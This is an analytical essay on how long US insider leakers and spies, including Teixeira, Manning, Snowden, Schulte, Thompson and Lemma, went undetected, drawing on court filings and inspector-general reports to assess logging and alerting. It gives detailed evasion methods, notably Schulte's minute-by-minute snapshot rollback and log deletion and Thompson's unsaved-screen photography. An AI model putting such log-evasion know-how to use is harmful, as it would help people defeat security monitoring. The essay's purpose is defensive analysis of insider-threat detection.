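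Most of Brinksman's seven months may have passed before the CIA noticed the leak. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), the CIA's director said that the arrest followed a referral from the agency, but he did not say when the referral was made. The same logs are therefore consistent with a long or a short investigation. If officials recognised their own report in the first article in March, they took up to 213 days to work out who had leaked it. If they first noticed on 28 September, when Chávez published a fundraising post saying that she had reported on classified CIA assessments, they had a suspect within 12 days.

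Even with routine logging, a press leaker can go more than seven months before being charged. Henry Frese, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee, disclosed secrets to two journalists in 2018 and 2019, according to the Justice Department's *Former DIA Employee Pleads Guilty to Leaking Classified Information to Journalists*. Prosecutors charged him in October 2019, at least nine months after he began.

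## Jack Teixeira: more than a year of disclosures, then arrest within days

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified intelligence for more than a year on Discord, a messaging platform popular with gamers. No journalist was involved for nearly all of that time. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, a week after the leak made the news. By then colleagues had four times noticed him looking at or discussing intelligence unrelated to his job. He pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years that November, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024).

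### From typed paragraphs to photographs

Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. The job came with a Top Secret clearance and an account on JWICS, a network that carries Top Secret intelligence. The account let him both maintain the system and read the intelligence on it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) pointed out that computer specialists need access to the system to maintain it but don't need to read the intelligence.

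Investigators dated the start of Teixeira's leaks earlier as they learned more. FBI agent Lueckenhoff's *Criminal Complaint* (2023) put the first posts in about December 2022, relying on one member of the chat group. Less than two weeks later, the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) cited records showing that Teixeira began opening hundreds of documents unrelated to his work in about February 2022. It also cited Discord messages in which he acknowledged posting classified information before December, and one from March 2023 in which he wrote that he had covered an event “for the past year”. *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, dates the disclosures from about January 2022. A researcher who used only the complaint would have measured four months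 of leaking instead of about 15.

At first he typed out paragraphs of text. He told another member he worried about being caught transcribing at work, so around January 2023 he began taking documents home and photographing them. Most of the photographs showed classification markings.

Teixeira's best-known chat group had roughly two dozen members, Sentinel Colorado reported, though the Justice Department counted hundreds of people across his groups, some of them clearly abroad. He invited them to request information on particular subjects. In February 2023 he opened a Top Secret document about the war in Ukraine, and about a day later another member reposted its contents elsewhere online. Material from the group eventually reached pro-Russian military bloggers and, according to The Day's *Air Force disciplines 15 people in Discord leaks investigation*, Twitter.

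The first press report appeared on 6 April, at least 36 days after that repost. Secrets can therefore be on the internet for weeks without triggering an investigation, because somebody has to see them, recognise them as genuine and tell the authorities or the press. Teixeira had announced in March that he was stopping his updates. If the other members had kept the material to themselves, he might have stopped without anyone outside the group learning of the leak.

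### Six days to a name

Lueckenhoff's affidavit gives the main steps of the investigation:

- **6 April 2023:** the leak became public.
- **10 April:** the FBI interviewed a member of the chat group, who said that the person posting the documents called himself Jack, seemed to live in Massachusetts and claimed to be in the Air National Guard.
- **12 April:** Discord gave the FBI the account's billing name, Jack Teixeira, and a billing address in North Dighton, Massachusetts. Teixeira had listed the same address on his Air National Guard paperwork.
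- **13 April:** the FBI arrested him at that address, and the chat-group member picked out his driving-licence photograph.

The undetected period was therefore about 14 or 15 months, from January or February 2022 to 6 April 2023, and the attribution period was six days. Officials may have learned of the leak slightly before the press reported it, which would move a few days from the undetected period to the attribution period.

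6 April 2023 is a better date for first suspicion than the summer of 2022, when a colleague first told the supervisor what Teixeira was reading. The Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* reported no evidence that his supervisors knew about the disclosures. They thought he was too curious about intelligence but did not connect this with a loss. Using the summer date would make the undetected period about five to seven months and the attribution period between seven and nine months.

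According to the affidavit, investigators identified Teixeira through the chat-group member and Discord's payment details, and government logs supported the identification. One agency's records showed that he had opened the Ukraine document about a day before its contents were reposted. A second agency, which monitors certain searches on its classified networks, found that he had searched intelligence reports for the word "leak" on 6 April. Lueckenhoff inferred that Teixeira wanted to know whom the government suspected. The affidavit does not state whether the search raised an alert that day or whether somebody found it later, so it is not evidence that live monitoring worked.

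Journalists also spoke to members of the group, but Lueckenhoff did not credit the journalists with identifying anyone. Their main known contribution was prompting the investigation, which followed the first news reports.

Access logs might have identified Teixeira without Discord's help. Investigators knew from the photographs exactly which documents to look up, as in the Winner case, and few computer technicians could have opened all of them. But the search would probably have taken longer than two days, because some of the material had been used to brief senior Pentagon officials and many people might have had a legitimate reason to read it.

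Teixeira tried to destroy the evidence. Agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home, and he appears to have deleted the Discord server. This did not affect the billing records or the government's logs.

### Four warnings inside the unit

The Air Force Inspector General's report, dated August 2023 and made public that December, gives the fullest account of what colleagues saw.

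| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did | Time before the leak became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down | 7 to 9 months |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop; wrote a memo | 203 days |
| 25 October 2022 | At a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop his “deep dives”; wrote a memo | 163 days |
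| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a memo; gave security officials a much reduced account | 66 days |

Nobody checked what was on the sticky note or whether Teixeira shredded it. In October he claimed that the information he cited was also available from open sources, but his superiors did not believe him. Only the January incident reached security officials, who did not inquire further because they received neither the memos nor an accurate description of the problem. After the arrest, prosecutors quoted the warnings in court to argue for keeping him in custody, Good Morning America reported.

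The Inspector General concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally failed to do so. Some unit members feared that security officials might “overreact”. Others wrongly believed that telling a supervisor was enough, partly because the military's instructions were inconsistent. Teixeira was serving under federal orders, so formal discipline required coordination with a squadron in Maryland. Some witnesses said this took extra time, and the report suggested that supervisors might write informal memos to avoid it.

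According to the report, if any of the people with a fuller picture had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted Teixeira's access and shortened the disclosures by several months. The dates make this plausible. Reporting him properly on 15 September could have ended the leak more than six months early, before he began posting photographs. Reporting him on 30 January could have ended it at most about two months early, and he was already posting photographs by then. Even in September, he had already been disclosing information for seven or eight months.

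The warnings may also have made the leak worse. His superiors twice told him to stop but let him keep his access, and within about three months of the second warning he was taking documents home. He said he changed methods because he feared being caught at work. If the warnings contributed to that fear, they encouraged him to hide what he was doing without making it harder to continue.

Starting on 7 September 2023, Air National Guard leaders took action against 15 people, ranging from a staff sergeant to colonels. The wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, lost his post. The Air Force also reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units.

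### Printing and night shifts

Teixeira worked on a three-person night crew. When no intelligence mission was running, the crew were alone in the Top Secret facility, and their main duties were to monitor the heating and cooling system and answer the phones. Maintenance jobs could leave one of them alone for hours.

There were no permission controls to monitor print jobs and no rules about what staff could print. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that anyone on the night shift could print large numbers of intelligence products “without supervision or detection”. That finding does not establish whether the printers kept logs. But Lueckenhoff cited only access and search records, while the affidavit against Winner also cited print records.

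A useful rule would have flagged any intelligence report that a maintenance crew printed while no mission was running. Such printing should have been rare, so reviewers could have checked each case. An alert for unusual working hours would not have helped, because Teixeira was scheduled to work at night.

Staff also followed one another through doors without separate badge checks and sometimes left their terminals unlocked. Both habits make audit trails less reliable because a door log doesn't record anyone who walks in behind a colleague, and an unlocked terminal lets one person act under another's name.

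### Weak monitoring or ignored warnings

Much of the evidence suggests that monitoring was missing or weak. Teixeira ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties, and the records were good enough for prosecutors to describe this pattern 13 days after his arrest. There is no public sign that anyone reviewed them earlier. In July 2022 he used his government computer to look up mass shootings. Fortune (2023) reported that those searches should have triggered an immediate referral, but if one was made, it did not stop him.

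A count of files might not have caught him either. If he had opened 600 documents between February 2022 and April 2023, he would have averaged about ten a week, far fewer than a busy analyst might read. His reading was suspicious because of his job, so an alert would have needed to compare each document's subject with the duties of the person opening it.

His unit had made that comparison harder. It encouraged computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, and many staff believed that a clearance entitled them to read anything on JWICS. If honest colleagues were also reading intelligence out of interest, a rule based on job duties would have flagged them too. The rule could have singled out Teixeira only if the unit had first enforced limits on what technicians could read.

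The other reading is that people had warnings and did not act on them. This is closer to the Inspector General's main finding. *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) likewise described the failure to report as the primary contributing factor. Colleagues saw him taking notes from a classified screen, which is stronger evidence than most log alerts provide. If an automatic alert had gone to the same supervisors, they would probably have just written another memo.

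But the Secretary of the Air Force had asked for an investigation of the unit's compliance and working environment, so the Inspector General's report was likely to concentrate on people's conduct. It did not test whether the agencies that ran the classified networks should have noticed Teixeira's searches. It discussed the Air Force's central insider-threat office, which combines monitoring data with reports from commanders, personnel staff and law enforcement. The Inspector General wrote that early notification and the ability to identify anomalous behaviour would have made full use of that office, which suggests that both were lacking.

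The two explanations apply to different periods of the leak. No colleague is known to have raised a concern before July 2022, so for the first five to seven months only better monitoring was likely to expose him. After that, the unit's failure to report is enough to explain why he continued. The failure to report probably accounts for more of the damage, because the later period included all the photographs and the documents that spread across the internet.

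Better logging would have helped in the later period only if the alerts went to someone outside the unit. Reviewers at the central office would not have known Teixeira or worried about what security officials might do to a colleague. Logs could also have supported the weak report that security officials received after 30 January. The unit had played down its concerns, but a routine check of his access history would have shown a year of reading unrelated to his job.

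Another option was more selective monitoring. Teixeira's background check had turned up some negative information. It did not prevent his clearance, but according to the report, it could have justified enhanced monitoring. Nobody passed the details to his unit. Closely monitoring only people with negative information in their background checks would keep the number of alerts manageable but miss insiders with clean records.

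### What changed afterwards

The Air Force reviewed security procedures across the service within 30 days of the leak and later announced reforms. The reforms included stricter enforcement of need-to-know rules for electronic and paper documents, clearer duties to report worrying behaviour, better physical security, new training, and checks that security records follow people who change posts. The Defense Department separately ran a 45-day review of how the military handles secret information, MeriTalk reported.

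The published list of Air Force reforms mostly addresses the failure to report and confusion over who may read what. It includes no automatic alerts or print logs, although its stricter rules for electronic and paper documents could involve both. The leak also prompted the State Department to review its own records, which exposed another insider, Abraham Lemma.

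## Manning, Snowden and Vault 7: bulk copying discovered through publication

Catching Teixeira sooner would have limited the damage because he leaked gradually, but earlier detection helps much less when an insider copies a whole database at once. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, and Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, all copied in bulk. In each case, the first publicly known sign of a loss was the publication of stolen material.

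### The amount lost before detection

A second measure of an agency's success is how much an insider takes before being detected, which the length of the undetected period alone does not show. If the theft is steady, the loss equals the rate multiplied by the undetected period. A spy who takes ten documents a week for nine years takes 10 × 52 × 9 = 4,680 documents. Catching the same spy after three years would limit the loss to 1,560.

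When an insider makes a single bulk copy, the loss stops growing once the copying ends. If somebody copies 500,000 documents in an evening, the agency has lost 500,000 whether it notices the next morning or nine years later. Earlier detection would shorten the undetected period but would not recover any documents. The same is true for companies, as when the engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded files at Waymo, Google's self-driving car business.

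Computer networks sped up copying as well as detection. If an agency caught insiders in a tenth of the time it took in the 1980s, but each insider copied 1,000 times as fast, the agency would lose 100 times as much material.

### Manning: a warning before the largest download

Manning went to Iraq in October 2009 and worked on SIPRNet, a military network for information classified up to Secret. According to FBI agent Brown's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant* (2017), she had downloaded four nearly complete databases by May 2010. These held about 90,000 reports on the war in Afghanistan, 400,000 on the war in Iraq, 800 assessments of Guantánamo detainees and 250,000 State Department cables. She sent the material to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents.

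Manning (2013), in *Pfc. Manning’s Statement for the Providence Inquiry*, told her court-martial that she carried the war reports out of the secure area on one rewritable disc in her uniform pocket on 8 January 2010. She uploaded them on 3 February, while on leave in the United States. Investigators later found 483,794 of the reports on a camera memory card, a number that would take a spy about 930 years to copy at ten a week.

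For the cables she used Wget, a program that downloads a list of files automatically. It ran in the background while she worked, from 28 March to 9 April, and averaged about 800 cables an hour, enough to pass the nine-year total of 4,680 in six hours. It may have run much faster on some days. *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables* (Fuller, 2013), written for a group that supported Manning, reports that logs showed 149,000 transmissions between her computer and the State Department's database in one day. Some of those could have been failed attempts, but if each had fetched a cable, 4,680 would have taken about 45 minutes.

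The number of documents leaked is a crude measure of harm. Manning told the court that most of the cables were unclassified, whereas the names of the 11 people Ames betrayed would fit on one page.

On 8 March she wrote to her WikiLeaks contact, whom Brown identified as its founder, Julian Assange, “ive already exposed quite a bit, just no-one knows yet”. But on 18 February WikiLeaks had already published a confidential cable about an Icelandic banking dispute, which Manning had copied three days earlier. On 29 March it posted confidential profiles of three Icelandic officials. Iceland's foreign minister told a newspaper the next day that this was the second such leak, Raw Story (2010) reported. The loss was therefore publicly visible 41 days after Manning took the war reports out, and American officials can hardly have missed it after 81 days, when the minister spoke.

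Nobody is known to have connected Manning with the leaks until she told an online acquaintance, Adrian Lamo, about them in May. Acting on his information, army investigators took her into custody on 27 May, 98 days after the first cable appeared. According to O'Brien in *Witness*, David Shaver, the army's forensic examiner, then searched her devices for items mentioned in her chats with Lamo. Publication had revealed the loss and a tip had identified Manning before the logs provided evidence.

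The logs could have helped detect the copying earlier. O'Brien (2013) noted in *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013* that logs from Intelink, a search engine on the classified network, recorded each computer's address, its searches and any use of Wget throughout Manning's deployment. The State Department's logs showed what users searched for and clicked on in the cable database. Shaver found that accounts linked to Manning had searched another government site for "WikiLeaks" more than 20 times and for "Iceland" about 25 times.

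After 18 February, investigators could have listed everyone who had opened the Icelandic cable and checked which of them had also searched for WikiLeaks. Well over 20,000 people had access to the database, but few soldiers in Iraq had any reason to read about Icelandic banks. Manning began downloading the cables in bulk 38 days after that date. A search as quick as the one that found Rahman, which took at most 20 days, would have found her in time to stop her copying the 250,000 cables. It would not have recovered the war reports, which WikiLeaks had held since 3 February.

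Manning also tried to make the logs less useful by asking Assange to help crack the password to an account not assigned to any one person. Brown found no evidence that they succeeded. If they had, the logs could have listed later downloads under that account's name, but they would still have shown the address of a computer she used.

### Snowden: eleven months of downloading

In March 2011, at the Senate hearing *Information Sharing in the Era of Wikileaks*, Senator Collins (2011) blamed Manning's thefts on an “astonishing lack of management and technical controls”. By then the Defense Department had disabled copying to removable media on most SIPRNet terminals. On the rest, new software was to report every such copy in real time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). These measures would have made it much harder for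 Manning to copy files onto her discs. President Obama issued his monitoring order in October.

The House Intelligence Committee (2016) dated the start of Snowden's mass downloading to 12 July 2012, nine months after the order, and reported that he took an estimated 1.5 million classified documents. The documents began to appear in the press in June 2013, so he went undetected for about 11 months. Because he identified himself publicly that same month, investigators did not need a long search for the source.

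If he copied at an even pace, he took about 4,500 documents a day, nearly as many as the ten-a-week spy takes in nine years. The total is an estimate of what he removed, which may be more than he gave to journalists.

Snowden later said that his breaking point was testimony to Congress in March 2013. The committee pointed out that he had started copying documents eight months earlier. Dating the theft from the testimony would shorten the undetected period to about three months.

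Snowden's managers reprimanded him after a workplace dispute two weeks before the mass downloading began, BloombergQuint (2016) reported. Insider-threat staff could have treated this as a possible warning and watched him more closely for a few months, although many people who are reprimanded never steal anything.

### Vault 7: an hour of copying, 321 days unnoticed

Schulte helped build hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that the stolen files, which WikiLeaks called Vault 7, showed how the agency broke into Apple and Android phones and tried to turn televisions into listening devices.

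For a time he was also an administrator of one of the center's servers. In March 2016 his managers moved him to another branch after disputes with a colleague. The following month he used his administrator powers to restore his own control of a project he had left. The agency noticed, warned him and ordered that another division take over the developers' administrator rights, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. But it did not detect the theft he committed days later.

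Patrick Leedom, a forensic witness for the government, described the theft minute by minute in the trial transcript *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2020). On 16 April administrators changed the passwords on the development network, but they left Schulte's digital key on the server and did not close a session he had opened there the day before. As a precaution, they also saved a snapshot (a copy of a system's exact state) of Confluence, a collaboration site. The snapshot still contained the old passwords.

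On 20 April a colleague emailed staff that Confluence would move to other hardware five days later. After that, Schulte's access to the old server would have been useless for reaching it. He acted the same evening:

- **5.29 p.m.:** He saved a new snapshot of Confluence as it stood.
- **5.35 p.m.:** He returned Confluence to the 16 April snapshot, which restored his old access, including access to the backups.
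- **5.42 to 5.43 p.m.:** He opened two backup files from 3 March. Leedom concluded that he copied them.
- **5.55 to 5.57 p.m.:** He deleted the server's main log files.
- **6.51 p.m.:** He returned Confluence to the 5.29 snapshot, which erased its record of the previous 76 minutes.
- **6.55 p.m.:** He deleted the 5.29 snapshot too.

Leedom had to reconstruct much of this from fragments. Schulte had displayed parts of the server's logs on his screen, and traces of that text remained in disk space that his workstation had marked as free. The server held similar remnants. Time stamps also helped, because only the 3 March Confluence backup had one showing that somebody had opened it after its creation.

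Schulte sent the files to WikiLeaks and had wiped his home computer's drives by 5 May. WikiLeaks began publishing on 7 March 2017, so the copying went undetected for 321 days. The FBI interviewed him and searched his apartment that month, so it had a suspect within 24 days, even though he had deleted the main logs. The publication had shown which network to examine, and his earlier misuse of administrator rights probably helped identify him.

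Proving the case against Joshua Schulte took much longer. In March 2020 a jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to the FBI. A second jury convicted him of the theft in July 2022, more than five years after publication. His 40-year sentence also covers child sexual abuse material that agents found on his computer.

### The CIA's own findings

The CIA set up a task force to investigate the loss. Its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) became public in redacted form after lawyers introduced it as evidence at Schulte's trial, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office.

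The task force estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages. The range was wide because the development network had no user activity monitoring, and investigators could not establish what had left it. An agency that does not know what was taken cannot easily decide which tools to abandon or whom to warn.

The network also lacked what the task force called a robust server audit capability. Users shared administrator passwords, removable media had no effective controls, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Most of the sensitive hacking tools were accessible to people who did not need them.

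Yet the network complied with all of the agency's requirements. The CIA had secured its main office system early, but it let units run separate "mission systems" under much weaker rules. More than three years after the national standards of 2012, the CIA had still not extended monitoring to the network on which it built its hacking tools.

The task force concluded that the agency learned of the theft only because WikiLeaks announced it. It wrote that if a hostile state had received the data and kept it secret, “we might still be unaware of the loss”. It said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

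This is strong evidence about silent theft, because the CIA was admitting its own failure in an internal document. The task force wanted more monitoring, so it had some reason to stress the lack of it, but the 321 days support its conclusion. The task force was also right to say "might", because it was writing only 18 months after the theft, and a defector, or a foreign service's sudden ability to block the CIA's tools, could have exposed a silent loss later.

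Better records might not have been enough unless the agency had stored them where Schulte could not tamper with them. The server logged administrators' commands, but an administrator could delete those logs. A monitoring system that immediately sent each entry to a separate machine would have preserved the evidence, and the deletions could have set off an alert.

Ordinary access controls may have protected the most valuable files. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools and their source code. That folder was better protected than the rest, and at several terabytes it was harder to remove.

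### Where earlier detection would have helped

| Theft | Amount taken | Copying time | Loss first visible | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, war reports | 483,794 reports | Finished by 8 January 2010 | 18 February 2010 | Publication of an Icelandic cable |
| Manning, cables | About 250,000 cables | 13 days, ending 9 April 2010 | 18 February 2010, before the bulk download | Publication of the same cable |
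| Snowden | An estimated 1.5 million documents | Up to 11 months, from 12 July 2012 | June 2013 | Publication in the press |
| Schulte | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | At most 76 minutes on 20 April 2016 | 7 March 2017 | Publication by WikiLeaks |

Late detection may be of little use against bulk copying, but bulk copying is also the most conspicuous thing an insider can do on a monitored network. Few people have a reason to open 1,000 documents in a day, so an alert at that level should produce far fewer false alarms than a rule that flags unusual reading. Backups and server moves would still set it off, but administrators could announce those in advance.

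An insider who knew about the limit might stay at 500 documents a day. At that rate, Manning would have needed 500 days instead of 13 to copy the cables. An effective limit therefore forces an insider to steal steadily rather than in bulk, so earlier detection again reduces the number of documents taken.

Prompt alerts would have prevented the copying of most of the cables and probably most of what Snowden took. If a reviewer had stopped Manning after one day at her average rate, about 230,000 of the 250,000 cables would not have been copied. Stopping Snowden after a month would have protected almost 1.4 million documents, assuming he copied at an even pace.

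An alert at 5.35 p.m. would have helped against Schulte only if somebody on duty had read it and cut off his access within minutes. A better opportunity came two days earlier, on 18 April. After the agency had tried to remove his administrator rights, he logged in to the server as an administrator three times and spent part of the evening looking through its logs. He also researched how to copy several large files, according to a timeline by the blog emptywheel. An alert for any administrator login by a person who had just lost those rights would rarely be a false alarm, and it could have prevented the theft.

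Investigators may still have time to recover a completed bulk copy before the insider passes it on. Manning had the war reports for 26 days before she uploaded them, and Schulte had the CIA's files for at most 15 days before he sent them. If the CIA had discovered the theft on the morning of 21 April, agents might have found the files at his home. WikiLeaks published ten months after that chance had passed.

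Detection can also end an insider's access. Manning was still taking documents on 3 May 2010, when she downloaded the cables from March and April, though the file was damaged in transfer. She lost access to the secure area five days later because of an altercation, not because anyone suspected her of leaking.

After leaked documents reach someone else, an agency can still warn the people they endanger. Many of the Afghan reports concerned local people who supported American forces. WikiLeaks did not publish the reports until July 2010, so the army had roughly two months after Manning's arrest to reach those people. The CIA had no such notice, although WikiLeaks held the agency's files for at least 306 days before publishing. With notice, the CIA could have used that time to withdraw exposed tools and protect the staff who used them. It would have needed much of that time, because the task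 force found that the center had not planned for the exposure of its tools.

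## Mariam Thompson and Abraham Lemma: covert spying found in access records

The CIA's task force feared that a foreign state could have taken the Vault 7 files without the agency ever finding out. Mariam Thompson, a military linguist, and Abraham Lemma, a computer technician at the State Department, both passed secrets to foreign contacts who had good reason to keep quiet. Nobody published the secrets, but the authorities caught both of them, and access records were important in each case. Lemma's case is stronger evidence that records can expose a covert spy, because the State Department has said how it found him, whereas the government has never publicly explained what first drew attention to Thompson.

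### Thompson: 57 files in six weeks

Thompson translated for American personnel who ran informants in Iraq. She began work at a special operations base in Erbil in mid-December 2019. On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed the Iranian commander Qasem Soleimani. According to her *Statement of Offense in Support of Plea of Guilty* (2021), a Lebanese man with whom she had an online romance then asked her for information about the informants who had helped to target Soleimani. She understood that the information would go to Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation.

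FBI agent Ray (2020) wrote in an affidavit that audit logs showed a "notable shift" in Thompson's activity from 30 December. Between then and 10 February she opened about 57 files on eight informants, which included their true names and photographs. On 19 February the FBI searched her quarters and found a note in Arabic under her mattress that named three informants. The logs helped tie her to the note, because she had opened reports on one of the people it named on two consecutive days in January. Agents arrested her on 27 February.

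Thompson tried to leave few traces. According to the *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, 2021), she pasted material from several files into a Word document, photographed the screen with her phone and closed the document without saving it. This did not affect the log entries for the original files.

Thompson spied undetected for at most 51 days, from 30 December, when her activity in the logs changed, to the search of her quarters. The period may have been a few days shorter, because she admitted only to spying after Soleimani's death, four days after the change. Her first extra reading could have been curiosity about American airstrikes on 29 December. She was still caught far sooner than most spies who succeed in passing secrets. But by then she had exposed at least eight informants and ten American targets by her own admission,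 according to the Justice Department's *Defense Department Linguist Sentenced to 23 Years in Prison*.

### What opened the Thompson inquiry

Military Times' *Defense Department linguist charged with leaking classified information to terrorist organization* (2020) reported that officials "noticed" the shift in Thompson's activity around 30 December. Ray's affidavit supports only the weaker claim that the shift began on 30 December, which investigators could have worked out in February by looking back through the logs. An earlier filing, *Thompson AFFIDAVIT* (2020), likewise refers to "a review" of her activity. It is hard to believe that officials noticed the shift at once and then let her open informants' files for six weeks while American forces in Iraq were under attack.

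The sentencing memorandum dates the discovery to February. Ray's count of files stops on 10 February, so somebody may have pulled the logs around then, though Thompson could also have stopped opening files. According to the transcript of her first interview, early on 27 February, one of the two interviewers mentioned getting to know her "in particular the past couple weeks", so investigators may have been interested in her by about 13 February.

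The inquiry could have started with an alert on informants' files, an informant who sensed danger, an intercepted message, or a colleague who saw Thompson using a phone in the secure area. The court papers feature the logs prominently, but that is only weak evidence that the logs started the inquiry. Prosecutors can describe logs in open court with little risk because every user knows they exist, while describing an informant or an interception could make that source unusable.

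### Lemma: found while he was abroad

Lemma worked evenings on the help desk of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research, the State Department's intelligence office, and days at the Justice Department. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (2023) states that he copied text from at least 85 intelligence reports between 19 December 2022 and 7 August 2023 and opened at least 48 more. Most of the 85 concerned one country, which press reports identified as Ethiopia, where he was born. He pasted passages into Word documents, deleted the classification markings and burned the files to discs. In 2022 he had also sent satellite imagery and other secrets to an Ethiopian intelligence official through an encrypted messaging app.

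In mid-April 2023 the bureau began a 60-day review of its Top Secret network. The arrest of Jack Teixeira that month had prompted it, Tucker (2023) reported in *U.S. contractor originally from Ethiopia arrested on espionage charges, Justice Department says*. During the review the bureau found information suggesting that a contractor had removed and transmitted secrets, according to a department statement quoted by ClearanceJobs.

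Lemma had flown to Ethiopia on 12 April and did not return to work until June, so he was away for nearly all of the review. The reviewers therefore almost certainly found him through stored records of what he had done before he left. No publication had revealed a loss, and there is no sign that a colleague had reported him.

A review of the network alone should not have revealed that Lemma had transmitted anything, because the network's records could show him burning a disc but not what he sent from a private phone. The department may have included in its account what the FBI learned later, or it may have had help from another source. But no other trigger has come to light, and the department had little reason to invent a review that also exposed its own lapse.

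He was arrested on 24 August, 71 to 131 days after the review first pointed to him, depending on when in the 60 days that happened. In the meantime he kept copying, taking material from at least 16 reports between 11 and 14 July. In August he was seen leaving with folded notes and with discs whose green labels marked them as unclassified. Waiting gave the FBI direct evidence that he was taking secrets out of the building, but it also let him take more.

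### A start date that moved back to 2021

Lemma first pleaded not guilty, but on 3 November 2026 he admitted conspiring to pass defence information to Ethiopia. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) dates the conspiracy from 2021. allAfrica's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) reported that, in a message of 18 December 2021, he shared information and asked for drones to be sent. The plea agreement, which the court has yet to accept, provides for a prison sentence of between 10 years and 21 years and 10 months. Sentencing is due on 14 April 2027.

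The table measures the time from each possible start date to mid-April 2023. The true undetected period could be up to two months longer.

| Evidence | Start date | Time to mid-April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying described in the charges | 19 December 2022 | 4 months |
| Unauthorised searches of other agencies' portals | July 2022 | 9 months |
| Classified document printed three days before a trip to Ethiopia | 6 February 2022 | 14 months |
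| Message admitted in the plea | 18 December 2021 | 16 months |
| U.S. Attorney's statement that he spied for "more than two years" | Before 24 August 2021 | Almost 20 months or more |

Based on his plea, Lemma went unnoticed for at least 16 months, though the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested on Espionage Charges* suggests about four. He was arrested at least 20 months after he began spying. That is roughly as long as Jonathan Pollard lasted in the era of paper files. Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, spied for Israel for about 18 months before his arrest in 1985.

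The State Department's records may not cover all of that time. Until December 2021, Lemma also worked for another agency, apparently the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. If his earliest material came from there, the State Department's logs would not show him taking it.

### Access outside one's duties

Neither Thompson nor Lemma copied in bulk. Thompson opened between nine and ten files a week, and Lemma opened or copied fewer than six reports a week during the time he was at work, so an alert set at 1,000 documents a day would have missed both. Thompson's increase was sudden only compared with her own earlier activity, and software would have had about two weeks of her records at Erbil to use as a baseline. Her honest colleagues may well have read more that week too, because protesters were attacking the American embassy in Baghdad.

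Lemma stood out because he had no work reason to open the reports. His job included moving material between systems, so burning discs was not suspicious in itself. But he was allowed to use another agency's classified portal only if a State Department employee had filed a specific service request, and the department confirmed that he had received none for the copying. A computer could compare the portal logs with the help desk's requests every night.

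Suppose 100 technicians each open five reports a month for genuine requests, and staff forget to record one request in ten. The check would find 50 unexplained openings a month, or one every two months for the average technician. Lemma would have had about 24 a month, so reviewers who ranked technicians by unexplained openings would have seen his name at the top almost immediately.

The same check would have been harder to run on Thompson. She had opened some of the files legitimately before, and her job was to translate for people who met informants. The software would have needed a current list of the informants each linguist was working with, and a task force might reasonably consider that list too sensitive to give to a monitoring office.

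The narrow subject of the reports was a second sign. If 2% of all reports concerned Ethiopia, a technician who opened 85 at random to test a portal would see one or two about the country. Lemma copied from at least 43 such reports. An analyst assigned to Ethiopia would read little else, so neither sign would reveal a spy who steals only from reports the job requires reading.

### Why nobody looked sooner

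The records had contained evidence of Lemma's unauthorised searches since at least July 2022, nine months before the review began. ClearanceJobs argued that the department's insider-risk programme had missed him, and that if his activity triggered an alert, nobody acted on it. The records made it possible to find him, but the timing depended on a leak by Teixeira, an airman in Massachusetts with no known connection to him. If Teixeira's chat group had not passed on the secrets he shared, Lemma could have returned from Ethiopia in June and continued spying.

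Regular reviews would depend less on luck. If a department started a 60-day review every six months, and each review caught anyone already active when it began, no insider of this kind could last more than about eight months, half of Lemma's minimum. Reviewers will miss some people, but even if each review had only an independent 50% chance of catching a long-term spy, the chance of going undetected through four reviews would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

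After the arrest, the department promised to strengthen "continuous security monitoring", according to CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage*. The Justice Department later reported that Michael Schena, a State Department employee, photographed at least four secret documents at work in October 2024, and that surveillance video recorded him photographing seven more in February 2025. His case is not a good test of the promise because photographing a document with a phone adds nothing to the network's logs, although opening it on a computer would.

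### How many more cases there may be

As of early December 2026, Lemma's appears to be the only American espionage case in which an agency has publicly credited a review of its own systems with finding the spy, though Thompson's may be another. Other recent cases began differently. According to the Justice Department, for example, a tip in March 2025 led the FBI to Nathan Laatsch, who worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division and had allegedly offered secrets to a friendly government by email.

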